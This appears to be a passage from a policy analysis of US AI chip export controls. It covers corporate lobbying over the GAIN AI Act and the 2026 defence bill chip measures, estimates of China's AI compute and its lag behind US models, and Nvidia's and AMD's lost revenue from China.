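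The evidence of a shortage was stronger for earlier dates and for the newest chips. In October 2024, Nvidia's Blackwells were booked up for about the next 12 months, and TSMC's advanced packaging had been fully booked that spring. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) quotes Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying in late October 2025 that the company had been short of space or power over the past few years, and not really of chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andrew Jassy, said a day later that the bottleneck might be power and could at some point move to chips. Both companies backed a bill against chip shortages while their executives were telling investors that chips were not their main constraint. The exemption is therefore a more likely reason for their support.

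Even if the shortage is real, China did not necessarily cause it. Nvidia sold few H20s there in the second half of 2025. Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed to reports that smugglers had moved at least $1 billion worth of chips in three months, but $1 billion is less than 3% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which was about $41 billion in a single quarter that summer.

The bill was easier to justify as insurance against a future shortage. Memory became scarce worldwide in 2026, and BIS approved large H200 sales to China, but deliveries stayed too small to matter much to American buyers. Nvidia reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

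Supporters told those who denied the shortage that if chips were plentiful, Nvidia could meet American demand, sign the certification and export the rest. Brookings explains that this might be difficult because nobody can predict a year of chip supply with confidence, and a regulator looking back at a backlog might decide that Nvidia should have foreseen it. Chinese buyers might also offer less, knowing that an American buyer could take the chips at the last minute. The effect on price is probably small, since Chinese buyers already face the risk that BIS will refuse the licence.

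Both critics also warned that if Nvidia left China to avoid the procedure, Chinese chipmakers would get its customers. This is also the general argument for selling older chips. CSIS adds that the bill was protectionism for American chip buyers, because it rationed chips that China could otherwise buy freely. That was no longer true of the H20, which had needed a licence since April 2025. The charge of favouritism is stronger against the exemption, which CSIS does not discuss.

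Brookings discloses that Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors. Its article opposed a bill that both companies supported, so the donations are unlikely to explain its conclusion.

### How the bill fell

Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) reported that the Senate included the GAIN AI Act in a package of supposedly uncontroversial amendments to its version of the NDAA. The Senate passed that version on 9 October 2025. The House version had no such provision, so negotiators from the two chambers had to decide whether to keep it.

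According to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, urged Senate Republicans in September to drop the GAIN AI Act. The administration feared the bill would conflict with recent chip deals with China and with a strategy of selling American technology widely. Nvidia led the lobbying against the bill, and negotiators left it out of the final NDAA that December. Trump announced the H200 sales within days.

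It is uncertain how much Nvidia spent on lobbying against the bill. InvestingLive gives $3.5 million for 2025 up to mid-November. Eastland reports that Banks told Huang in a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the bill. American lobbying filings list a company's total spending each quarter and the subjects it raised, but not how much it spent on each subject. The two figures could therefore be Nvidia's total lobbying spending for most of 2025 and for the whole year, with only part of it spent on this bill. Even $5 million would buy only about 125 B300s. Access to the president was probably worth more to Nvidia than its lobbyists were.

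At the same hearing, Huang said the highest-end chips should go to American companies. Banks asked why Huang had called the bill "detrimental" a year earlier. Huang said he did not recall the remark, which reporters had heard at the Capitol, and claimed not to know the bill's details.

Parts of the GAIN AI bill survived. The supply certification in the January 2026 rule is similar to the bill's test but does not include the right to buy first. The bill's exemption for trusted companies reappeared in the AI Overwatch Act.

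### What cloud providers oppose

Cloud providers have been much less supportive of controls that limit where they can build. In December 2024 five trade groups wrote to the White House to oppose the draft AI Diffusion Rule. Their letter, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), argues that country caps would push customers towards Chinese suppliers and that BIS lacked the capacity to run a worldwide licensing system. It also says exporters would have to add up their competitors' sales to know whether a country had reached its cap. BIS partly addressed this last objection in the final rule by having each small buyer certify its own purchases.

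Oracle was the harshest critic among the large cloud companies. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025), executive vice president Ken Glueck attacked the draft ten days before its publication. He accepted controls on AI for weapons of mass destruction and on the development of the most advanced models, but saw no reason to regulate ordinary cloud services. He proposed that the government concentrate on very large data centres, which use too much power to be hidden.

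A month later Glueck returned to the subject in *America Last*, this time objecting to the limits on how much of its computing power a trusted operator could put in the 143 second-tier countries, 25% in total and 7% in any one:

25% ÷ 7% ≈ 3.6

Glueck concluded that the rule in effect reduced 143 countries to three and a half. That would be true only of an operator that used its full allowance in each country it entered, and the same operator could instead have put 1% in each of 25 countries. The limit would mainly have stopped a company from building several very large sites in places such as the Gulf, India and Malaysia, which was part of the limit's purpose. Glueck's complaint about the security standard is stronger. The standard came from American rules for government data, one of which requires the data centre to be under US jurisdiction, and Glueck said that no data centre abroad met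 the standard.

Microsoft asked for a narrower change. Smith wanted the government to drop the country caps but keep the security standards for trusted data centres. Smith wrote that customers in countries such as Poland and India now doubted that they could buy enough capacity in future. Microsoft had just announced a $700 million expansion in Poland. It had said in January that it was confident about complying with the security rules, according to SunStar's *Google urges for less stringent AI copyright rules*. Smith's proposal would have removed the caps, which were Microsoft's main problem, and kept a requirement that large companies can meet more easily than smaller competitors.

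Google accepted the rule's security aims but complained of "disproportionate burdens" on American cloud companies, Fortune (2025) reported. Nvidia said the rule would weaken American competitiveness, according to GeekWire. Anthropic's *Securing America's Compute Advantage* instead called for a stronger version, with lower limits on what companies in second-tier countries could import without a licence, and warned that delay would encourage Chinese stockpiling. Anthropic does not sell chips, so the lower limits would have cost it little directly.

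| Company | AI Diffusion Rule | GAIN AI Act | The three bills of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Wanted to drop the caps and keep the security rules | For | No known position |
| Amazon | No known position | For, privately | No known position |
| Google | Against | No position | No known position of its own |
| Oracle | Against | No known position | No known position |
| Nvidia | Against | Against | Against much of them |
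| Anthropic | For, and wanted it stricter | For | For all three |

The industry's clearest statement on remote access is a September 2025 letter from the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group with about 80 member companies. ITI (2025) warned that the Remote Access Security Act could make American companies less competitive. It acknowledged improvements in a Senate version but wanted the text narrowed to particular concerns such as malicious cyber activity. None of the four large cloud companies is known to have taken a public position of its own on the act or on the November 2026 rule.

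American cloud providers have mixed interests in the November rule. The exemption for American-owned buyers in the five newly controlled countries favours them over local competitors, but the limit on renting to Chinese customers could be costly for a company with large Chinese tenants abroad. *The Information* reported in 2024 that ByteDance was also renting Nvidia chips from Oracle inside the United States, where the rule doesn't apply. A company with such customers has a reason to oppose the Remote Access Security Act even if it can accept the rule.

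Most of the industry wants more money for BIS. Microsoft, Anthropic and ITI have all asked for it, and ITI backs a proposed increase of $122 million. The extra funding would mean faster licences for exporters and better enforcement for companies that want strict controls.

### How three bills reached the 2026 defence bill

The sponsors of the 2026 bills began earlier and built more support in committee than the GAIN AI Act's sponsors had. According to American Compass, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0 in March and the Match Act by 36 to 8. In July Senate leaders put all three into a large amendment to their version of the NDAA. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Sen. Jim Banks's office, reports that this version shortened the ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China from two years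 to 18 months. The defence bill then stalled in the Senate for unrelated reasons, including Democratic opposition to the war with Iran.

The chip measures now had support in both parties. In August, the right-leaning groups American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action asked House leaders to keep them. Chalfant (2026) reported in *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* that the White House and the technology industry opposed the measures.

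ITI wrote to Congress again on 3 September, this time asking it to remove all three bills. It called 18 months "an eternity" in a fast-moving market and argued that even the impression of more government control over American technology was harmful. Anthropic, which supported the bills, left the group in response. *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026) quotes an ITI spokesperson as saying there was a "broad consensus" among members against the bills.

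Individual companies may not share such a consensus. ITI said that its 2025 letter did not represent the position of any single member. OpenAI belonged to ITI in September 2026, but by mid-November it had privately told lawmakers that it supported tighter controls on chips and chipmaking tools, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*. Kasanmascheff also writes that OpenAI had been considering the measures for months. OpenAI argues publicly that a secure American lead in chips would let developers pace their work responsibly and give governments time to improve oversight. It also wants the United States to build more AI infrastructure, which would serve its own need for compute.

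About a week after Xi's visit to Washington in September, Politico reported that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House to press Congress to drop the chip restrictions. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill* says that their main target was the AI Overwatch Act and that they also sought changes to the Chip Security Act. They argued that broad limits would speed up China's development of its own chips. The Match Act is not among their reported targets, perhaps because restricting chipmaking tools would hold back their competitor Huawei without stopping any of their own sales.

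The same approach had worked for Nvidia in 2025, but two events in the autumn of 2026 made it harder. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. On 29 October, the *New York Times* had reported that American intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive with close ties to Huang to be a Chinese intelligence asset, which Beijing denies. Huang then resigned and returned. Sponsors of all three bills cited the affair or took the opportunity to call for the bills to pass, *The Korea Times* reports, and Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Democratic speaker of the House, promised to work for them. The outgoing Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, also supported adding chip restrictions.

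The scandal also drew attention to lobbying outside debates over bills. According to the *New York Times*, Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed for suspected smuggling until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Lau and colleagues note that a department spokesperson said the department had followed proper procedure. The order of events doesn't prove that Nvidia caused the transfer, which may have happened because the Justice Department can bring criminal charges and Commerce can't.

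The White House moved partway towards Congress's position. It gave technical advice on the Match Act and added remote-access limits to the AI Overwatch Act, although *The Information* reported that Nvidia was among the strongest opponents of such limits. Trump did not publicly endorse the package. Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* reports that in late November the House-passed NDAA still contained nothing comparable to the Senate's chip ban. The GAIN AI Act had been in the same position before it failed.

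As the negotiations closed, Nvidia looked for Democratic lobbyists and, on 30 November, announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where chips are. Only months before, industry groups had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Eastland reports that the latest version of the Chip Security Act would accept either location tracking or "inventory monitoring", so Nvidia may be able to comply with software it already has.

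On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the leading negotiators to accept the three bills, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so the bills have a good chance of becoming law. If they do, companies will lobby over the regulations that BIS has to write, including the standards for location checks and perhaps the conditions an American cloud company must meet to count as trusted.

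## Checking whether the controls slowed China's AI

The companies lobbying Congress over tighter controls disagree about whether the existing ones have worked. According to 80,000 Hours, Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said after DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025 that the controls had failed. Anthropic says they have held China back, but that loopholes and copying have kept the gap with the US small.

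Chip controls can slow Chinese AI only if fewer chips reach Chinese developers, the developers end up with less compute, the shortage changes what they do, and their models are worse as a result. The effect can disappear at any of these steps. For example, a developer can rent chips it can't import, or copy a rival's model that it lacks the compute to match. Checking each step requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the controls, which nobody can observe.

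### Chip deliveries

Legal imports didn't fall at first. ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that China bought Nvidia A100s equal to about 62,000 H100e before October 2022, A800s and H800s equal to 155,000 in the following year, and H20s equal to 224,000 from then until April 2025. With AMD's chips, China's legal purchases come to about 460,000 H100e, only 2.3% of the 20 million that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide.

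Nvidia said in November 2023 that China and a few other restricted destinations had been providing 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept that share, it would have had the equivalent of 4 to 5 million H100 chips. This estimate is crude and perhaps too high, since American companies multiplied their spending after 2023 and Chinese companies might not have kept up.

By early 2026 Nvidia described itself as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market. The American and Chinese governments were both responsible, because a Chinese technology company could not use Nvidia's H200 chips while obeying both. According to Tom's Hardware, American regulators required Chinese buyers to use their H200s only inside China, while Beijing told its technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad.

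Other channels made up for part of the loss. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the limits, and used them for AI. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be roughly 1.2 to 2 million H100e, depending on the mix of chips. This is two to three times Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling up to the end of 2025, but the *No Red Flags* figure covers a later date and may include chips that China bought before the rules restricted them.

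### China's total compute

ChinaTalk's April estimate is the most detailed public breakdown of China's compute by source. It combines data from sales, company reports and known data-centre projects with simulations that estimate how much compute China gets through smuggling and remote access.

| Source | H100e | 90% range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
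| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Remote access | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

A colleague instead estimated the compute that China's developers would need to train and serve their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement offers only limited reassurance, because the second estimate depends heavily on how busy the chips are assumed to be. If it assumes they are busy 60% of the time but they are actually busy 30% of the time, the true stock is twice the estimate.

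The Institute for Progress published a newer estimate in October 2026, which Mint reports attributes about 24% of China's AI compute to remote access and about 22% to smuggling. Press accounts of the Institute's work differ on the total. The German article *Chip-Exportkontrollen* gives 1.7 million H100e for the end of 2026, and ServerNews gives 4.6 million.

The lower figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's. Epoch AI puts smuggled chips at 660,000 H100e, roughly a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, which implies a total of nearly 2 million. Its report counts only hardware inside China, while the Institute also includes chips rented abroad, so the Institute's total should be larger. Without the rented chips, the Institute's 1.7 million falls to about 1.3 million. For both figures to be right, China would have had to lose a third of its chips during a year in which it was buying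 and making more.

The most likely explanation is that the German article labelled B300-equivalents as H100s. The Institute often counts in B300-equivalents, and the two sets of figures differ by a factor of 2.7 for 2026 and 2.9 for 2027. A B300 is worth 2.3 to 2.5 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic and up to 3.8 in TPP, so this mistake would produce a gap of roughly that size, though no single conversion fits both years exactly.

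The higher figure, 4.6 million H100e, fits Epoch AI's estimates well. Subtracting the 24% that is accessed remotely leaves 3.5 million inside China, about 1.5 million more than a year earlier. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 in 2026. If smuggled chips are 22% of the total, they come to about 1 million, which is 350,000 more than Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025. Other Chinese chipmakers and the million graphics cards could plausibly supply the remaining 270,000 or so of the increase.

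Chinese official figures are another check. A government speech that a reader pointed out to ChinaTalk put the country's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025 (an exaflop is a quintillion operations per second). It had reached 2,592 exaflops by the end of September 2026, according to 24 часа's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). Neither figure is labeled as counting 16-bit or 8-bit operations. If officials count 16-bit operations, an H100 does about 989 trillion a second and the totals are 1.6 million and 2.6 million H100e. If they count 8-bit operations, the totals are half that, which would be too low to fit the other estimates.

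| Estimate | Date | H100e | Includes chips rented abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, implied | End of 2025 | Nearly 2 million | No |
| Chinese government, if 16-bit | End of 2025 | 1.6 million | Probably not |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 2.8 million | Yes (1.8 million without them) |
| Chinese government, if 16-bit | September 2026 | 2.6 million | Probably not |
| Institute for Progress, via ServerNews | 2026 | 4.6 million | Yes |
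| ChinaTalk, implied | November 2026 | About 6 million | Yes |

The last row comes from ChinaTalk's newer model, which puts remote access at about a fifth of the total and rented compute in large clusters at 1.2 million H100e. Rented chips make up a larger share, about a third, of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models, because rented clusters are bigger and newer than most clusters in China. In April ChinaTalk thought distance would make rented chips unsuitable for large training runs, but it has evidently changed its view.

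China's official compute total rose 146% in the year to September 2026, almost as fast as the world total by Epoch AI's figures. The controls seem to have kept China's share low without stopping its compute from growing.

Estimates of America's lead over China in AI computing power range from about seven times to 16 times, partly because they compare different things. The lower figure comes from Epoch AI, whose shares of 72% for America and 10% for China cover all the AI chips that have ended up in each country since 2022. The higher figure, from the Institute for Progress, compares the leading American AI companies with the leading Chinese ones and includes the computing power they rent. China's computing power is also more scattered. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to estimate that one of China's largest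 AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

### What Chinese developers say and do

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. When DeepSeek released its V3.2 model in December 2025, it said in its technical report that the model's knowledge of the world was narrower because it had been trained with less compute. Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research.

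Other statements are more mixed. Tencent said in May 2025 that it had enough chips to train several more generations of models. That November it told investors it would spend less on equipment than planned because AI chips were in short supply. It said it still had enough for its own use, but its cloud customers were affected by the shortage. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the same month that the company couldn't add servers as fast as orders came in, but he described a worldwide shortage of components, which American companies also faced.

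Delayed releases are a more visible sign of a slowdown. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had postponed releases because it lacked advanced chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Moonshot expects the time between its releases to double if it loses all access to chips overseas.

All these companies have reasons to misrepresent their chip supply. A developer may exaggerate a shortage to excuse a disappointing model, win a subsidy or persuade Washington that its controls only help Huawei. It may hide a shortage to reassure investors or to avoid embarrassing Beijing, which wants China to look self-sufficient. A company using smuggled chips would also want to understate how many it has.

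The trouble Chinese companies take to use foreign chips would be hard to fake, and it suggests that Chinese chips don't meet their needs. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. According to ChinaTalk, ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, and BIS returned the applications without deciding them. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese developers had trained six leading models on Blackwells, chips they could only rent or smuggle.

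Developers also seem to have put more work into using fewer chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese research shifted towards compressing models and running them more efficiently after the October 2022 controls. It also measured how often programmers copied open language-model projects to build on them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones.

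The American projects serve as a comparison group, so a worldwide surge of interest in AI can't explain the difference. A popular Chinese release in the same weeks could explain it, and Beijing was already promoting open software before 2022. Jin and colleagues therefore describe an association and don't claim that the controls caused the change. Lack of money would also encourage the same research. Chan told a House committee that limited access to compute and capital, along with Beijing's own priorities, had pushed Chinese companies towards efficiency and wider use of AI.

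### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one index, then checks how long ago an American model first reached the best Chinese model's score. It finds that the lag has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14. In a more recent comparison, it put Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI also reports a four-month lag for open-weight models since January 2026, but that figure covers models from any country and a shorter period.

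Government tests give similar results. In September 2025, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's models trailed on nearly all of them, most clearly in programming and hacking. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that a joint American and British assessment in 2026 put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind in hacking. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports that the British government has estimated that the leading Chinese open-weight models lag by about eight months.

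Scores can give a very different impression of the gap between American and Chinese AI. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6% in July 2026, a record low, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on an Artificial Analysis index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, a gap of 28%. New American models and a change in the second index's method explain part of the difference. The percentage gap also shrinks as a test becomes too easy. If one model scores 96 and another 90, the gap is about 6%, but the weaker model makes two and a half times as many mistakes.

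Measuring China's lag in months avoids that problem but introduces two others. First, Epoch AI dates models by public release, which understates the American lead because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lag to account for this. Second, the amount of progress a month represents changes over time. The British government estimates that frontier capabilities now double every four months, compared with every eight before. An eight-month lag is now two doublings instead of one, so China can fall further behind in capability while its lag in months stays the same.

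### What benchmarks leave out

A benchmark measures how well one copy of a model answers a fixed set of questions. As RAND pointed out, China could have a model as good as the best American one and still run far fewer copies of it. It would also have less compute for research, which was Lin's complaint. A company with 16 times as many chips can try 16 times as many ideas for its next model, but that advantage may not affect scores for a year or two.

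ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, and 80,000 Hours reports that ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. These figures don't prove a shortage of chips, since Chinese companies give away many of their best models and their customers pay less for software. Prices are slightly better evidence of one. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens for K3, more than some versions of the leading American models cost, and K3 is too large to run on an ordinary computer.

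### Why the gap isn't larger

If compute were all that mattered, China should be further behind. The Institute for Progress estimates that an advantage of 16 to 1 should be worth about 13 months. Since 16 is four doublings, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months:

expected lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂(compute ratio)

The Institute attributes most of the difference between 13 months and the observed gap to distillation, which it thinks recovers about 6.5 months. Under this formula, 6.5 months corresponds to two doublings in the number of chips, or four times as many.

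Distillation happens on a large scale. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Anthropic had found DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges. By September, Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In an experiment by DeepSeek, training a small model on 800,000 examples from a stronger DeepSeek model raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. This shows how well the method works, but not how much Chinese companies gained from American models. Anthropic's message counts don't measure that gain either. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and Beijing rejects the charge.

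Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, independently estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk points to other benefits of following close behind. American developers pay high prices for new training data and practice tasks, which suppliers sell to others for much less a few months later. Chinese developers can also read published research and avoid methods that have failed elsewhere.

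Talent also helps China. More than half of the authors at NeurIPS, the main AI conference, are of Chinese origin. But keeping that talent depends partly on compute. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, Dan Wang notes that many Chinese researchers move to the United States because they can use far more chips there.

Better algorithms are a weaker explanation. DeepSeek has found real savings, but it publishes them, so American companies can use them too. Anson Ho of Epoch AI argues that companies with more compute should find more such improvements, because they can run more experiments.

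The compute needed to match an existing AI capability also falls very quickly for everyone. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that it halves every two to three months. At that rate, a company with a sixteenth of its rival's training compute would reach the same level 8 to 12 months later. So even very effective chip controls would produce a lag of months, and a seven-month lag is poor evidence that the controls failed.

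The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much the controls have added to the lead. If China would have had twice as much compute without them, the ratio would be 8 to 1 and the expected lead would be 3.25 months shorter, about half of the gap that Epoch AI measures. Nvidia's earlier sales suggest a smaller difference, with China at 4 to 5 million H100e instead of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million, which would shorten the lead by 1.7 to 2.7 months. Both results assume that distillation would have helped China just as much. They also leave out the controls on chipmaking machines. Without those, Huawei might be producing far more chips.

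### Other reasons for the gap

American companies would probably lead even without export controls, because they have more money. Fortune (2026) reports that American private investment in AI in 2025 was more than 23 times China's $12.4 billion. That comparison omits much of the spending by the Chinese state and large technology companies, but they are behind as well. According to Brookings, Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chinese start-ups are even further behind. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

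Black-market prices help show whether Chinese developers lack money or chips. Smuggled chips sell for 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price, which wouldn't happen if developers were simply too poor to buy more. Alibaba could also afford more chips than it has been able to get. Half of one year's share of its budget would buy about 220,000 B300s at $40,000 each, equivalent to roughly 500,000 H100s. The controls therefore limit large companies' purchases more than lack of capital does, though start-ups may be short of both capital and chips.

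Electricity favours China, which has plenty of it, while Fortune describes an ageing American grid that could hold back new data centres. If anything, power shortages reduce the American lead.

Beijing's policies have also reduced the compute available to Chinese developers. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) criticises China for allocating AI chips inefficiently among companies. Beijing's refusal to let companies buy H200s freely did more damage. If the roughly 880,000 chips that BIS had approved by May 2026 had all arrived, they would have raised China's total by about a fifth, or about one month by the formula. Anyone measuring the effect of American controls in 2026 has to subtract this loss.

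### A comparison that would isolate the controls

Comparing China before and after the controls began in October 2022 can't isolate their effect, because ChatGPT appeared the following month and changed spending everywhere. A gap between China and the United States could also reflect differences in money and talent. A French developer such as Mistral can buy any Nvidia chip, yet its models have generally trailed the best Chinese ones, so access to chips alone is not enough to produce leading models.

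The November 2026 rule offers a better opportunity because it affects Chinese developers unequally. Moonshot rents most of its training compute abroad, while some larger companies have stockpiles at home. Researchers could measure each developer's lag before the February 2027 deadline and again a year later:

effect of the rule ≈ change in lag of heavy renters − change in lag of other Chinese developers

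If Moonshot's lag grew from six months to ten while the other Chinese developers' lag grew from seven to eight, the rule would account for about three months of Moonshot's increase. Subtracting the other developers' one-month increase removes the effect of anything that affects all Chinese developers equally, such as faster American progress.

Changes in distillation could distort the comparison. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, and it introduced them only weeks before the rule took effect. If Moonshot relied on distillation more than its competitors did, the defences would also increase its lag. Comparing the gap across different abilities could help separate the two causes. Distillation helps most with reasoning and programming, so a gap that widened mainly in programming would suggest that the defences were the cause. A chip shortage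 that limited pretraining should show up more in general knowledge, the weakness that DeepSeek blamed on its smaller training budget.

The comparison would still involve only a few companies. ByteDance, which has both a stockpile and large leases in Malaysia, fits neither group. Researchers would also need to know how much compute each company lost. Cloud providers have this data, and the November rule requires chip suppliers to collect some of it, so BIS could do this study better than anyone outside the government.

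## Costs to exporters and the effect on Chinese chipmaking

Export controls reduce sales for the companies that would have supplied Chinese developers. Critics argue that those sales go to Chinese chipmakers instead, who use the money to catch up. Company accounts show the lost sales fairly clearly, but it is much harder to establish that the controls made China's chip industry grow faster.

### Nvidia's sales in China

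In August 2022, weeks before the October rule, the US government told Nvidia that the company would need licences to sell the A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia warned that the requirement put about $400 million of sales at risk in one quarter, then kept much of the business by designing the A800 and H800.

NVIDIA (2026) gives its revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters. Its financial years end in late January.

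| Year to January | Chinese customers | All customers | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $12.3 billion | $60.9 billion | 20% |
| 2025 | $25.0 billion | $130.5 billion | 19% |
| 2026 | $19.7 billion | $215.9 billion | 9% |

Nvidia's sales to Chinese customers doubled in the year to January 2025, even though BIS had tightened its export limits in October 2023. They fell only after Washington halted H20 sales to China in April 2025. The figures cover all Nvidia products, including gaming chips, and some may have gone to other countries. The H20 accounted for less than $5 billion of the $19.7 billion in sales in the latest year.

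NVIDIA (2025) reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter to April 2025, and a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it no longer expected to use. It reversed $180 million of the charge after selling about $650 million of H20s outside China. After Washington agreed to license the chip, finance chief Colette Kress said H20 revenue could reach $5 billion in the following quarter if geopolitical problems eased (Fortune, 2025). In its annual report, NVIDIA (2026) said it had earned about $60 million under those licences.

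The H200 brought in more revenue, but on worse terms. In the first half of its current financial year, NVIDIA took another charge of $0.4 billion for H200s it did not expect to sell, and said it had been unable to pass any of the 25% tariff on to Chinese customers (NVIDIA, 2026). If the H200 earned the company's overall gross margin of 75%, a tariff on the full price would take a third of the gross profit on each chip.

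Figures from IFP help explain why Nvidia absorbed the tariff. By those figures, the H200 offers about 16% more processing speed and 32% more memory bandwidth per dollar than Huawei's 910C. If Nvidia had raised the H200's price by 25%, the chip would have offered 7% less processing speed per dollar than the 910C and only 6% more memory bandwidth. Chinese buyers would still have had reasons to prefer it, such as Nvidia's more reliable software.

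Nvidia's licensed sales of the H200 and related chips to China reached $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about 2% of its revenue. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the next quarter, plus or minus 3%, without any data-centre computing sales in China. That range of $3.9 billion either way is larger than the previous quarter's licensed sales to China. Fortune reported that Nvidia had also left possible H20 sales to China out of its August 2025 forecast, and its February 2026 forecast assumed no data-centre computing sales there.

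A rough estimate of the loss assumes that China would have kept its earlier share. In the year to January 2024, Chinese customers bought about 25 cents' worth of Nvidia products for every dollar that other customers spent. Other customers spent $196.3 billion in the year to January 2026, so:

lost revenue ≈ 0.254 × $196.3 billion − $19.7 billion ≈ $30 billion

This implies Chinese sales of about $50 billion in an open market, the same figure Jensen Huang gave analysts in August 2025 for Nvidia's opportunity in China that year. The estimate is probably too high, because American companies increased their AI spending unusually fast. Beijing also caused part of the loss by discouraging purchases that Washington had approved. Even so, $30 billion is large compared with the write-downs, though small next to the $85 billion by which Nvidia's total revenue grew that year.

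The cost of losing a customer depends on whether another buyer wants the chips. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November 2026 rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That would be 10% to 14% of that revenue at its latest quarterly rate. Kress said the rule would not affect total revenue, because Nvidia had a backlog of orders. Both could be right, because Nvidia can sell the chips to other buyers while demand exceeds supply, and the loss would appear once supply caught up.

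### AMD and the toolmakers

AMD was less able than Nvidia to absorb the cost of the restrictions. In the second quarter of 2025, it took a charge of about $800 million for the MI308, the chip it designed for China. The charge was about 10% of its quarterly revenue, much the same proportion as Nvidia's H20 charge, but AMD made an operating loss while Nvidia still made a large profit. AMD had expected the restriction to cost it about $1.5 billion of revenue in 2025. It recovered some of that by selling about $390 million worth of MI308s to China in the last quarter, several times what Nvidia earned from licensed H20s.

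China matters more to the companies that make chipmaking tools. The companies assign sales to countries in different ways, so the table is only a rough comparison.

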